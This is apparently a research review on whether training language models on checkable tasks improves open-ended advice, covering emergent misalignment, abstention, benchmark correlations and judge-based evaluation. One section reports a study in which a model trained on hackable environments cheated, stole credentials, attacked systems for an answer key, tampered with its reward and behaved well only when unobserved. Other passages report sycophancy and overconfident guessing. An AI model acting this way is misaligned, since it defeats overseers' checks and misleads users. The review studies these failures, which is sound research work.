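| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

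Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B got slightly better at the checkable tasks, while their bad behaviour rose by more than a fifth of the full range. A developer who looked only at the checkable tasks would have approved both models. The drop in coherence would have been a clue, but to find it the developer would have had to read answers to open questions, which is already a test in the target domain.

When Domingues and colleagues trained the models on good answers to the same prompts, bad behaviour hardly changed, so the harmful answers caused the problem, not fine-tuning itself. They found no clear relationship between model size and the effect, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found a fairly strong one (a correlation of 0.67). The two newest models were the least affected. This may reflect progress, though for Qwen3.8-27B it may also be because the training method left much of the network's unusual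 architecture unchanged. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

### Rewards from faulty checkers

Something similar can happen in reinforcement learning without anyone writing harmful answers. If a checker has a flaw, a model can learn to get the reward, and so raise its recorded source score, without doing the task as intended. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained a model of the same class as the company's Claude Opus on 80 production environments (tasks with their checkers) that they knew to be hackable. The model learned to cheat on them and also behaved worse elsewhere. In simulated security tests, it stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. The starting model never made an unauthorised attack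 in these tests. The trained model was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it gave advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader.

The trained model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and nothing to gain from misconduct. Qi and colleagues say that ordinary behavioural tests make the problem very hard to detect. This matters for certifying advice by sampling, because the model might answer the question about the mother well in a private conversation and quite differently if the prompt mentioned that someone would score the reply.

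Qi and colleagues chose flawed environments on purpose, so we can't use their study to estimate how often this happens in normal training. They regard their setup as a plausible picture of a training run without serious efforts to prevent reward hacking, and tentatively suggest that reward hacking contributed to recent security incidents involving AI models. In its assessment of such incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since added direct tests for the behaviour, including a security exercise with no permitted solution.

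### What reduces the harm

The obvious remedy is to repair or remove the faulty environments, which Anthropic says it is doing. Qi and colleagues expect repairs to miss some cheating, and recommend also monitoring training transcripts and using *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that the request calls for the unwanted behaviour. The comparison group that received insecure code on request was trained in a similar way. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a result in which inoculation prompting cut emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%, though targeted prompts could bring much of it back.

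Schreiber and Goldstein favour stopping training early. Seven of their runs on insecure code ended in misalignment, and in five of these an earlier saved copy had learned at least 90% of the coding task without becoming significantly misaligned. With the medical data, no such copy existed. Betley and colleagues are more doubtful about early stopping because in their runs the model kept getting better at the coding task after misalignment had appeared. Picking the right copy also requires testing each one for misalignment, so early stopping can't replace target labels.

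### Models that stop saying "I don't know"

Training on competition mathematics can make a model worse at something needed for giving advice, even when the answer key is accurate. A developer therefore can't blame all such harm on bad answers or bad checkers, as they could for the models above.

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition problems. They then gave the models unanswerable questions, such as word problems missing an essential number, and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. On one set of word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave this reply 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The rate fell for all four models, though none had been good at this before training.

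The reward explains why. A correct answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If the model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p on average, so it never does worse than abstaining. Suppose instead that abstaining earns a reward a. Abstaining then pays better whenever

$$p < a$$

so with a = 0.3, training favours a guess only if it has more than a 30% chance of being right. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the size of this reward does control the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. In *TruthRL* (2025), a reward that only distinguished right from wrong raised accuracy strongly but drove the model towards never abstaining.

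*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Two of its categories fit the question about the mother: questions that leave out necessary details, and questions whose answer depends on a personal viewpoint. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average than the ordinary models they came from. They often gave a definite answer even after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to use this when they respond.

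Both of those reasoning models learned by imitation, so the 24% doesn't measure the effect of RLVR. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared saved copies of Tulu 3 from successive training stages, and found that the RLVR stage reduced abstention. Imitation can have a similarly large effect. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 factual questions unanswered, while a version trained to imitate a reasoning model left 76 and one trained by reinforcement learning left 63. Accuracy on the questions they all attempted stayed at about 17%.

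The results were better for a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. It left 81 questions unanswered, compared with 480 for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3, but its accuracy on shared questions was higher (34.6% versus 27.5%) and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy was smaller (0.32 versus 0.50). Tu and colleagues conclude that these side effects are neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR.

They are also fairly easy to repair. Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded "I don't know" on those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate of correct abstention rose from 8% to 85% on the word problems and from 9% to 99% on factual questions that nobody can answer. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 90% to 85%. The smallest model's behaviour hardly changed until 30% of the problems were unanswerable.

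The jump on factual questions is an impressive case of transfer from mathematics, but every question in that test was unanswerable, so a model that declined all factual questions would have scored 100%. The tests of whether the models still answered questions they could answer used only mathematics and physics problems.

"I don't know" is seldom the best reply to a request for advice. If a user asks about leaving a job, the model needs to ask for the relevant details the message leaves out. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) partly addresses this by also rewarding a follow-up that correctly identifies what is missing. Its checker can judge the follow-up only because the missing information is known for each training question.

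### Is there any warning on the source side?

Scores on the training task are a weak guide to misalignment elsewhere. Across Schreiber and Goldstein's saved copies, progress on the insecure-code task had an average correlation of only 0.07 with misalignment on their main benchmark. Training loss, which measures how poorly a model fits its training answers, is more informative, but a low loss is not reassuring. In most of the cases that Zhang and colleagues examined, models with lower loss on the harmful data were more misaligned elsewhere.

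Reading the training data works better. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts, before training, whether a dataset will make a given model significantly worse in a given way, such as more sycophantic. A language model reads the dataset and rates how strongly and broadly it encourages misconduct. A simple statistical model then combines these ratings with how often that failure usually occurs and the original model's existing tendency towards it. Given one case where the failure appeared and one where it didn't, the system correctly ranks the first as higher risk in 80% of such pairs. Leading language models that forecast from a sample of the data alone were correct for 48% to 65%, where guessing would score 50%.

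The system's predictions are useful for deciding which datasets to inspect, but they fall well short of a guarantee. The system was right about 70% of the time on a test set split evenly between cases with and without the failure, but only about 22% of cases in the original test set showed the failure. If it is equally accurate on both kinds of case, then out of 1,000 cases it would catch about 150 of the 220 failures and raise about 240 false alarms. It also depends on target labels from other models, because it learned from the measured outcomes of earlier training runs. Chen and colleagues tested it only on imitation training and used multiple-choice questions as a proxy for open-ended behaviour.

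A forecaster that reads examples might well find nothing wrong with 40,000 correctly marked mathematics problems. A developer could have predicted the loss of abstention without any labels from the target domain, because the reward never gave credit for "I don't know". Faulty checkers are harder to spot, but people can look for them before training and read the transcripts during it.

These experiments are not evidence that ordinary mathematics training often makes models dangerous. Training on secure code or on good answers did little harm in the controlled comparisons, and mathematics training usually raised the chat scores of base models. A developer could therefore try to keep the guarantee by requiring harmless data, sound checkers, and a reward for admitting ignorance. These are sensible precautions, but each one rules out a failure that researchers found by testing models outside the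 training task, and the list gives no reason to think they have found all such failures.

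## What comparisons of released models show

Most of the training experiments above used small open models. Leading developers train much larger models on many more checkable tasks, and transfer might differ at that scale. Outsiders can't repeat that training, but they can compare the published scores of released models.

Released models are hard to compare because companies rarely publish what they trained them on. Suppose a new model solves more mathematics problems than its predecessor and also scores 20 points higher on a benchmark of open-ended requests. Transfer from mathematics could explain the whole gain, but so could training on open-ended requests with a reward model, which the developer may also have done. The mathematics training may even have lowered the score by 5 points while the training on open-ended requests raised it by 25. Hu and colleagues ran a controlled experiment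 partly because the 18 released models they compared differed in what they were trained on.

### One factor behind many scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. To measure how strong this pattern is, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale every column to have a variance of 1. They then look for the weighted sum of the columns that captures the largest share of the total variance. This sum is the *first principal component*. If every pair of p benchmarks has the same correlation r, its share is

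$$\frac{1 + (p-1)\,r}{p}$$

so 12 unrelated benchmarks give a share of 8%, and 12 benchmarks with correlations of 0.79 give 81%.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compared the scores of 96 configurations (a model at one reasoning setting) on 12 benchmarks, using the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs every model through the same tests. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component captured 79% of the variance in scores. The second component was smaller than expected from random numbers.

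In other collections of benchmarks, the first component captures from about half to nine tenths of the variance. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* is from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines 39 benchmarks into a single index. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) borrows its method from research on human intelligence, where the first component typically captures 40% to 60%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses Artificial Analysis's scores for a larger set of models, and *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) studies creative tasks.

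| Source | Models | What the benchmarks test | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Mathematics, science, programming, computer use, video, games | About 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | Ten standard benchmarks | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | Knowledge, science, programming, instructions, professional tasks | 79% |
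| Beaty and colleagues | 83 | Six kinds of creative work | 82% |
| Krakauer | 19 | Knowledge, mathematics, programming, science | 90% |

None of Zhu's twelve benchmarks or Krakauer's five covers personal advice, and neither do the benchmarks with the most weight in Epoch AI's first component. We therefore can't use these scores to determine how closely the quality of a model's advice follows their common factor.

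GDPval is the benchmark in Zhu's set that comes closest to testing advice. It uses paid professional tasks from 44 occupations and ranks models by comparing their work in pairs. Zhu tested how well scores on eleven benchmarks predict scores on the remaining four, which are GDPval and three other benchmarks of practical work. For models left out of the fitting, a simple average of the eleven scores accounted for 77% of the variation, and a version with three factors accounted for 81%. So scores on at least one open-ended benchmark correlate with scores on the others.

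Like accuracy-on-the-line, this estimate requires other models' scores on the benchmark being predicted, which Zhu already had. The eleven predictors also included the other three practical benchmarks. Developers sell these models for professional work, so they have a strong reason to train for it directly.

### How much of the factor is the calendar?

Two skills can be closely correlated across models even if training one does nothing for the other. Suppose developers improve mathematics and advice every year by separate efforts. Across all models, the differences due to release date have a standard deviation of 15 points on each skill, and the remaining differences, which are unrelated between the skills, have a standard deviation of 5. The correlation between the two skills is then

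$$\frac{15^2}{15^2 + 5^2} = 0.9$$

Among models released on the same day, it is zero.

Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. But it warns that a wide range of model release dates raises these figures. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank the newer model higher.

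In Zhu's data, release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing this time trend lowered the factor's share of the variance shared across benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5 to +33 points, so the true effect could be large or zero. The adjustment also removes real progress, some of which may be transfer.

Krakauer divided the models by period instead. On four benchmarks, the first component's share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% for models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to train models heavily for reasoning. The last group contains only four models, so this is only weak evidence that reasoning training makes abilities less uniform.

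Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so more mathematics training would also improve a model's advice. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of that work because customers want every ability. More mathematics training would then have no effect on advice.

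The smaller second component in Epoch AI's data slightly favours the contingent world. Models score highly on it if they are good at operating computers but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five are all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence, since the component is only borderline significant.

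### Creative work

The closest work to a factor study of open-ended tasks is by Beaty and colleagues, who ran 83 models on 67 collections of text tasks, including stories, humour, metaphors and scientific ideas. A model's score in one of six creative domains predicted its scores in the others well.

The overall creativity score was less closely linked to performance on checkable tasks. Its rank correlation was 0.62 with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and 0.55 with a set of letter puzzles that test reasoning. If 0.62 were an ordinary correlation between normally distributed scores, a model one standard deviation above average on MMLU-Pro would have an expected creativity score 0.62 standard deviations above average, with a 95% range from −0.9 to +2.2. Such a model would probably be more creative than average, but it could easily be less creative.

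Beaty and colleagues also tested the same models under different conditions, which avoids the problem of undisclosed training. Switching on extended reasoning, the behavior that RLVR develops most, raised creativity scores on five tasks by a modest 0.34 standard deviations of the change between conditions. In a test on a different set of models, telling them to "be creative" instead of "be effective" raised scores by 1.40.

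### How often models guess

Even on questions with answer keys, models can differ greatly in how often they guess when they don't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in business, law, health and other fields, and a model may decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't fully correct:

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

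Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra lacked the right answer, it gave a wrong one 51% of the time. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the current version of the test, 4%. The firm revised the questions in October, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable.

The model with the most right answers also gave more wrong answers than a less accurate model. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 46, so it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which works out to about 59% right and less than 5% wrong. If the user with the sick mother asks about the rules for paid leave, Fable is more likely to give the right rule, but also more likely to state one that doesn't exist.

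Developers can change this behaviour between releases. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 92%, and Artificial Analysis found that Astra improved on that without losing accuracy. When the benchmark launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed guessing to tests that don't penalise wrong answers. The same incentive led Song and colleagues' models to say "I don't know" less often.

Zhu's twelve benchmarks include AA-Omniscience, but only as a single score that penalises wrong answers. That score can rise with the common factor because models know more, so the factor is weak evidence of how a particular model behaves when it doesn't know an answer, which matters a great deal for advice.

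### Do fuzzier skills keep up?

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* claimed that every capability the company can measure, including the "squishier" ones, "has so far followed the same curve". Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, replied that fuzzier skills improve less and may level off at a lower point.

Anthropic's strongest evidence comes from its own engineers' work. On their most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what a solution would look like, Claude's success rate rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. In one such task, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to one obscure setting in about two hours.

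Anthropic also tested judgment about research. It found 129 moments when a researcher had chosen poorly and taken a detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 in 51% of these comparisons, and from the best model of April 2026 in 64%. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

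These results show progress on messy tasks, but success on these tasks is not very hard to verify. The crashes either stop or continue, and the judge of the research decisions could read what happened next. Nobody has such a record for the choice of whether to leave work or stay. Anthropic also trains Claude most intensively for coding, so transfer may explain little of the gains. Both measurements use Claude as the judge. Anthropic says that large gaps remain in choosing which goals to pursue.

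Ord's fuller argument appears in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). It starts from how much a model can learn from each token. When a model learns to predict text, every token provides new information, which Ord puts at about 3 bits late in training. In RLVR, the model may write 10,000 tokens and then learn only whether the answer passed. If it passes with probability p, that verdict carries at most

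$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time and 0.47 when it succeeds 90% of the time. Even at 1 bit, RLVR provides 30,000 times less information per token than predicting text, and the gap grows with longer tasks.

Ord's best guess is that the drawback of RLVR is a loss of breadth. Text prediction taught models about thousands of subjects that nobody was testing, from fashion to Ming dynasty politics, so a better benchmark score was a sign of improvement in other subjects. RLVR can greatly improve a model in the subjects developers choose, but Ord expects less improvement in the rest. As a precedent, he points to DeepMind's early work on Atari games, where reinforcement learning on one game usually made it harder to learn another.

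The bit calculation is sound, but it doesn't establish that the learning is narrow. Ord acknowledges that it gives only an upper limit on what a model can learn, and that some bits are worth much more than others. The mathematics student model that Zhu, Alur and Kang compressed to 7,726 bits also did far better than its original model on general knowledge. Some of that gain may reflect the form of its answers, but the result shows that a very small change can affect more than one domain.

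### Practice that nobody can repeat

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, gave another reason for doubt that month in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He asks why models have improved more slowly at using computers than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether an online order went through. Part of his answer is that a domain has to be "grindable" as well as easy to check. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same coding task in identical sandboxes, but a shop will block a thousand bots that try the same checkout.

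A model's advice can't be checked or practiced through repeated trials, because nobody can replay a user's year a thousand times with different replies. Training in other domains could still improve it, but Patel calls it "an open empirical question" whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) generalizes that far. One of his tests is whether a model trained this way could have given Lyndon Johnson better advice on winning his 1948 Senate race than his own judgment did.

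For *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers in September for the most likely technical reason why superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036. Beren Millidge of Zyphra described models that excel at everything people put into a benchmark or training environment but still fall short outside it. Millidge thought this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already generalizes to some extent in practice. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, who led the work on human feedback behind ChatGPT, agreed with the scenario and added that models are held back by weaknesses such as poorer judgment and an inability to check their own work well enough. For Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, the question was how far today's methods are from the best possible learner. These answers aren't forecasts, because Patel had asked the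 researchers to imagine that the transformation hadn't happened.

Some evidence also suggests that progress on hard-to-check work is easy to miss. A researcher gave 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, three attempts each to reproduce an experiment in which two programs, one of them lying, argue over which digit an image shows, while a judge sees only six pixels. Models had been improving on a list of 14 requirements since GPT-3.5, but almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed, which made the ability seem to appear suddenly. Some late failures were subtle, such as a missing minus sign that made the liar cooperate with its opponent.

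This supports Anthropic's side, because users who reject every answer below some standard won't notice answers getting closer to it. But it is only one task, and mostly a programming one, for which the researcher could write down what a correct solution needs.

### Slower progress or a lower ceiling

Ord's reply combines two possibilities with different consequences for a developer. If training on checkable tasks only improves advice more slowly, more of it will eventually be enough, but if the improvement levels off at a lower point, no amount of that training will be enough.

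Another researcher's estimate, posted on a forum, fits the first possibility. For two close tasks, such as solving olympiad problems and comparing the clarity of two proofs, the researcher estimates that training outside the domain takes roughly 3 to 10 times as many samples to reach the same performance. This is a guess, and the researcher notes that the multiplier wouldn't really be constant.

Early results can't distinguish a multiplier from a ceiling. Suppose that n examples of advice would raise a model's quality to 100n/(n + 10,000) points out of 100. If it takes 10 mathematics problems to match one example of advice, n problems would raise it to 100n/(n + 100,000). If mathematics problems can't raise quality above 50 points, n problems might raise it to 50n/(n + 50,000). At 1,000 problems, both formulas give about 1 point.

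| Mathematics problems | Ten times slower | Lower ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9 | 8 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 91 | 48 |

A developer could tell them apart only by training copies of one model on increasing amounts of checkable tasks, leaving out open-ended training, and measuring open-ended quality at each stage. Leading developers could do this at full scale. The scores of the models they release can't replace this experiment, because training directly on open-ended tasks can keep open-ended quality rising when it would otherwise have leveled off.

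Epoch AI suggests testing released models on unusual tasks they were never trained on, to see whether the scores still follow the common factor. This would help distinguish the deep world from the contingent one, but outsiders don't know which tasks qualify when a model's training data is secret. Developers could help by confirming which kinds of tasks they left out.

The small-model results are more consistent with a lower ceiling. In Yin and colleagues' comparison, General-Reasoner-4B was trained on about 230,000 web questions but scored lower on AlpacaEval than a model trained on 1,000 chat prompts, which a multiplier of 10 can't explain. But the two models came from different teams with different training settings, and AlpacaEval doesn't test advice, so the ceiling for good advice could be higher or lower.

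## Measuring the quality of advice directly

Someone has to judge a model's advice directly to measure how good it is. Those judgments are the target labels that Hoeffding's inequality and the cross-domain theorem of Zhu, Alur and Kang both require. The judges must first decide what counts as a wrong reply.

### What counts as an error

Suppose the model tells the user with the sick mother to keep the job and pay a carer. This could be an error in at least four senses:

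- *Departure from expert consensus*: a panel of social workers and financial advisers would have recommended something else.
- *A failed rubric item*: the reply leaves out something that a list of requirements demands, such as a question about savings.
- *A bad outcome*: a year later, the savings are gone or the mother has fallen again.
- *Regret*: the user wishes they had ignored the advice.

The same reply can be good by one definition and bad by another. The panel might endorse the carer and the reply might satisfy the whole rubric, but the mother might still fall on the carer's day off. The fall would be more a matter of bad luck than bad advice, so one outcome is weak evidence about one reply.

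Judging advice by its outcomes requires many people and a long wait. Suppose a developer randomly gives some people a model's advice and others none, and the advice reduces the share who regret their decision after a year from 30% to 25%. Detecting that difference would require about 1,250 people in each group, at 5% significance and 80% power. The developer will probably have replaced the model by the time the results come in.

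Even a perfect trial can't show how often the advice was wrong, because nobody sees what would have happened under the other advice. Suppose researchers tell half of a large group to leave their jobs and the other half to stay. Everyone complies, and a year later 60% of each half are content. Perhaps the choice made no difference to anyone, or perhaps 40% of people would be content only if they left, 40% only if they stayed, and 20% either way. Both cases produce the same data, however many people take part. But telling everyone to leave is a mistake for 40% of people in the second case and for nobody in the first.

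Regret is easier to measure, since it takes one question. But the user has to compare their life with one they can only imagine, and someone who gave up a career may be reluctant to conclude that it was for nothing. Because of these practical problems, most evaluations of advice rely on experts and rubrics.

### HealthBench and its successors

Medicine has the most developed example, HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese benchmark, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics for 5,000 conversations about health. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion has a point value, which is negative for things a reply should not do. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* describes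 the score as the criteria met compared with the maximum possible.

A scoring rule like this lets strengths make up for a serious fault. Suppose a rubric for a message about chest pain gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 5 for asking when the pain began and 5 for explaining the danger, and subtracts 8 for suggesting that the user first take a painkiller and rest for an hour. A reply that does all four scores 12 out of 20, or 60%, even though following it might kill the user. An average score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that 60% of replies are acceptable.

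ClinConsensus uses a threshold instead. Each of its 2,500 cases has 30 criteria, and a reply that covers too few of them (the threshold is 10) gets no credit. This is closer to judging each reply acceptable or not, which a guarantee needs, although a reply could still pass while containing a dangerous sentence.

OpenAI publishes scores on the full benchmark, on a harder subset, and on a version restricted to criteria that at least two physicians validated. These are percentages from a chart that OpenAI made when GPT-5 was new, so they are history by now:

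| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 67.2 | 46.2 | 95.7 |

GPT-4o scores 88.7% or zero depending on which conversations and criteria count. That gap is far larger than any sampling error, so a developer who reports a two-point margin of error without justifying the choice of rubric has left out the larger uncertainty.

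More recent scores are hard to compare with these. LLMReference's *HealthBench* lists three model variants with scores between 55.8 and 57.0 in June 2026, but those scores are adjusted for length because a longer reply has more chances to satisfy a criterion. OpenAI still uses the benchmark, and its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has sections on HealthBench, MentalHealthBench, and mental health tests with adversarial simulated users.

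### How far the judge agrees with doctors

Physicians couldn't grade every reply from every new model, so HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 as its judge. OpenAI checked GPT-4.1's grades against 60,896 physician grades on 34 criteria that many conversations share, and got a macro-F1 of 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which uses HealthBench's rubrics and judge to study Google's AI summaries, repeated the check on 3,000 of the responses and got 0.707.

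F1 measures agreement on one verdict:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{both give it}}{\text{times the judge gives it} + \text{times the physician gives it}}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Suppose the judge and the physician each mark 700 of 1,000 criteria as met, and they agree on 580 of those. They also agree that 180 criteria are not met, so their raw agreement is 76%. The two F1 scores are 0.83 and 0.60, which gives a macro-F1 of about 0.71. A judge that guessed at random, with the right share of "met" verdicts, would score 0.5.

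Physicians don't agree with each other very closely either. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, GPT-4.1 matched the doctors about as well as they matched one another. A better judge model couldn't remove the disagreement among doctors. Using more doctors per reply might help if their mistakes are independent. If three doctors are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. *HealthBench Professional*, a successor built on tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, has at least three physicians write and adjudicate each rubric. But if the doctors disagree because they weigh comfort against survival differently, a vote only records which view is more common.

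The check against physician grades also covered only a minority of the criteria. Of the 41,180 criteria that *Does the Citation Matter?* applied, 85% were each written for a single conversation, and the physician grades cover only criteria shared across conversations. The judge may be just as good at applying the rest, but this check doesn't show that.

If 5,000 random conversations were each judged acceptable or not, Hoeffding's margin would be 1.9 points. But as ClinConsensus notes, language models generated most of HealthBench's conversations, and OpenAI filtered them for quality. A margin computed from them applies to other conversations produced in the same way, not to the messages that worried people actually send. HealthBench Professional's tasks are more realistic, but they were chosen partly because they are difficult for current models, so its scores probably understate everyday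 performance.

None of these benchmarks tests advice on whether to leave work for a sick parent. Someone could write a rubric for that, and developers already train on rubrics. But the physicians mostly agree on which outcomes are good, such as a patient surviving a heart attack, and someone writing a rubric for this decision could not rely on similar agreement.

### Users prefer flattery

Asking users whether the advice was good would be simpler, but they would probably overrate advice that flatters them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants in all. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Participants rated the flattering replies as higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. The flattery also reduced their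 prosocial intentions, which matters a good deal when the request is about a quarrel with someone else. The experiments measured intentions, so the effect on later behavior could be smaller.

More labels of this kind don't help. Suppose a candid reply is always better than a flattering one, but users pick the flattering one 60% of the time. With 100 comparisons, a developer might be unsure which reply users prefer. With 10,000, the margin of error is 1.4 points, and the developer can be very confident in the wrong answer. A judge model may pick up the same preference if someone tunes its instructions until its choices match those of users.

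### When the judge is off by ten points

Suppose a developer has settled on a standard, has a random sample of real requests, and uses a judge model to decide whether each reply meets it. With 2,050 cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 3 points at 95% confidence. That is the margin for the share of replies the judge would approve. The share that really meet the standard differs from it by the judge's *bias*:

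$$\text{bias} = P(\text{judge approves a bad reply}) - P(\text{judge rejects a good reply})$$

where each probability is a share of all replies. If the developer knows only that the bias lies somewhere between −10 and +10 points, the honest margin is 3 + 10 = 13 points. More cases shrink only the first part.

| Number of cases | Margin with a perfect judge | Margin with a bias of up to 10 points |
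|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.1 | 16.1 |
| 2,050 | 3.0 | 13.0 |
| 20,500 | 0.9 | 10.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 10.1 |

If the judge approves 85% of 2,050 replies, the true share of good replies could be anywhere from 72% to 98%. Even with a million replies, the range would narrow only to 75%–95%.

An agreement rate doesn't show how biased a judge is. In the example with 76% agreement, the judge wrongly passes 12% of criteria and wrongly fails another 12%, so its bias is zero. If all its mistakes were in one direction, its agreement would be the same but its bias would be 24 points.

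Comparing two models with the same judge is safer only if the judge is equally biased about both. Suppose it approves 85% of one model's replies and 80% of another's. If it rates the second model accurately but overrates the first by 10 points because that model's replies are flattering, the second model is better, by 80% to 75%.

### Correcting a cheap judge with a few expert labels

The bias is a number, and a developer can estimate it. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) does this by having experts label a small random sample of the replies that the judge has also graded. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) attributes the method to a paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues in *Science*. In the form that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives, the corrected estimate is

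$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\hat Y_j - Y_j\big)$$

Here p̂ is the share of a large sample that the judge approves, and m is the number of replies with expert labels. Ŷ_j is the judge's verdict on the j-th of these (1 for acceptable, 0 for not) and Y_j is the expert's. The sum counts how many more replies the judge approved than the experts did.

Suppose the judge grades 10,000 replies to requests for advice and approves 78%. Experts then label a separate random sample of 400, with these results:

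| | Expert accepts | Expert rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 272 | 48 |
| Judge rejects | 8 | 72 |

The judge approved 320 of the 400 and the experts approved 280, so the judge's approval rate is 10 percentage points too high. The corrected estimate is 78% − 10% = 68%.

Its uncertainty has a part from each sample. The variance is approximately

$$\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{d - b^2}{m} = \frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.14 - 0.10^2}{400} \approx 0.00034$$

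where n is the size of the large sample, d is the share of replies on which judge and expert disagree, and b is the bias. This gives a 95% margin of about 3.6 points. The 400 expert labels alone would give 70% with a margin of 4.5 points, so the judge has done the work of roughly 200 further expert labels. If it takes an expert ten minutes to assess a reply, that saves more than 30 hours.

Almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400 expert-labeled examples. Even with unlimited grades from the judge, the margin would be 3.5 points. A more accurate judge would help much more than additional grades. If the judge had wrongly approved only 12 of the 400 and wrongly rejected 4, the margin would be 2.1 points. Experts working alone would need to label nearly 1,800 examples to match that.

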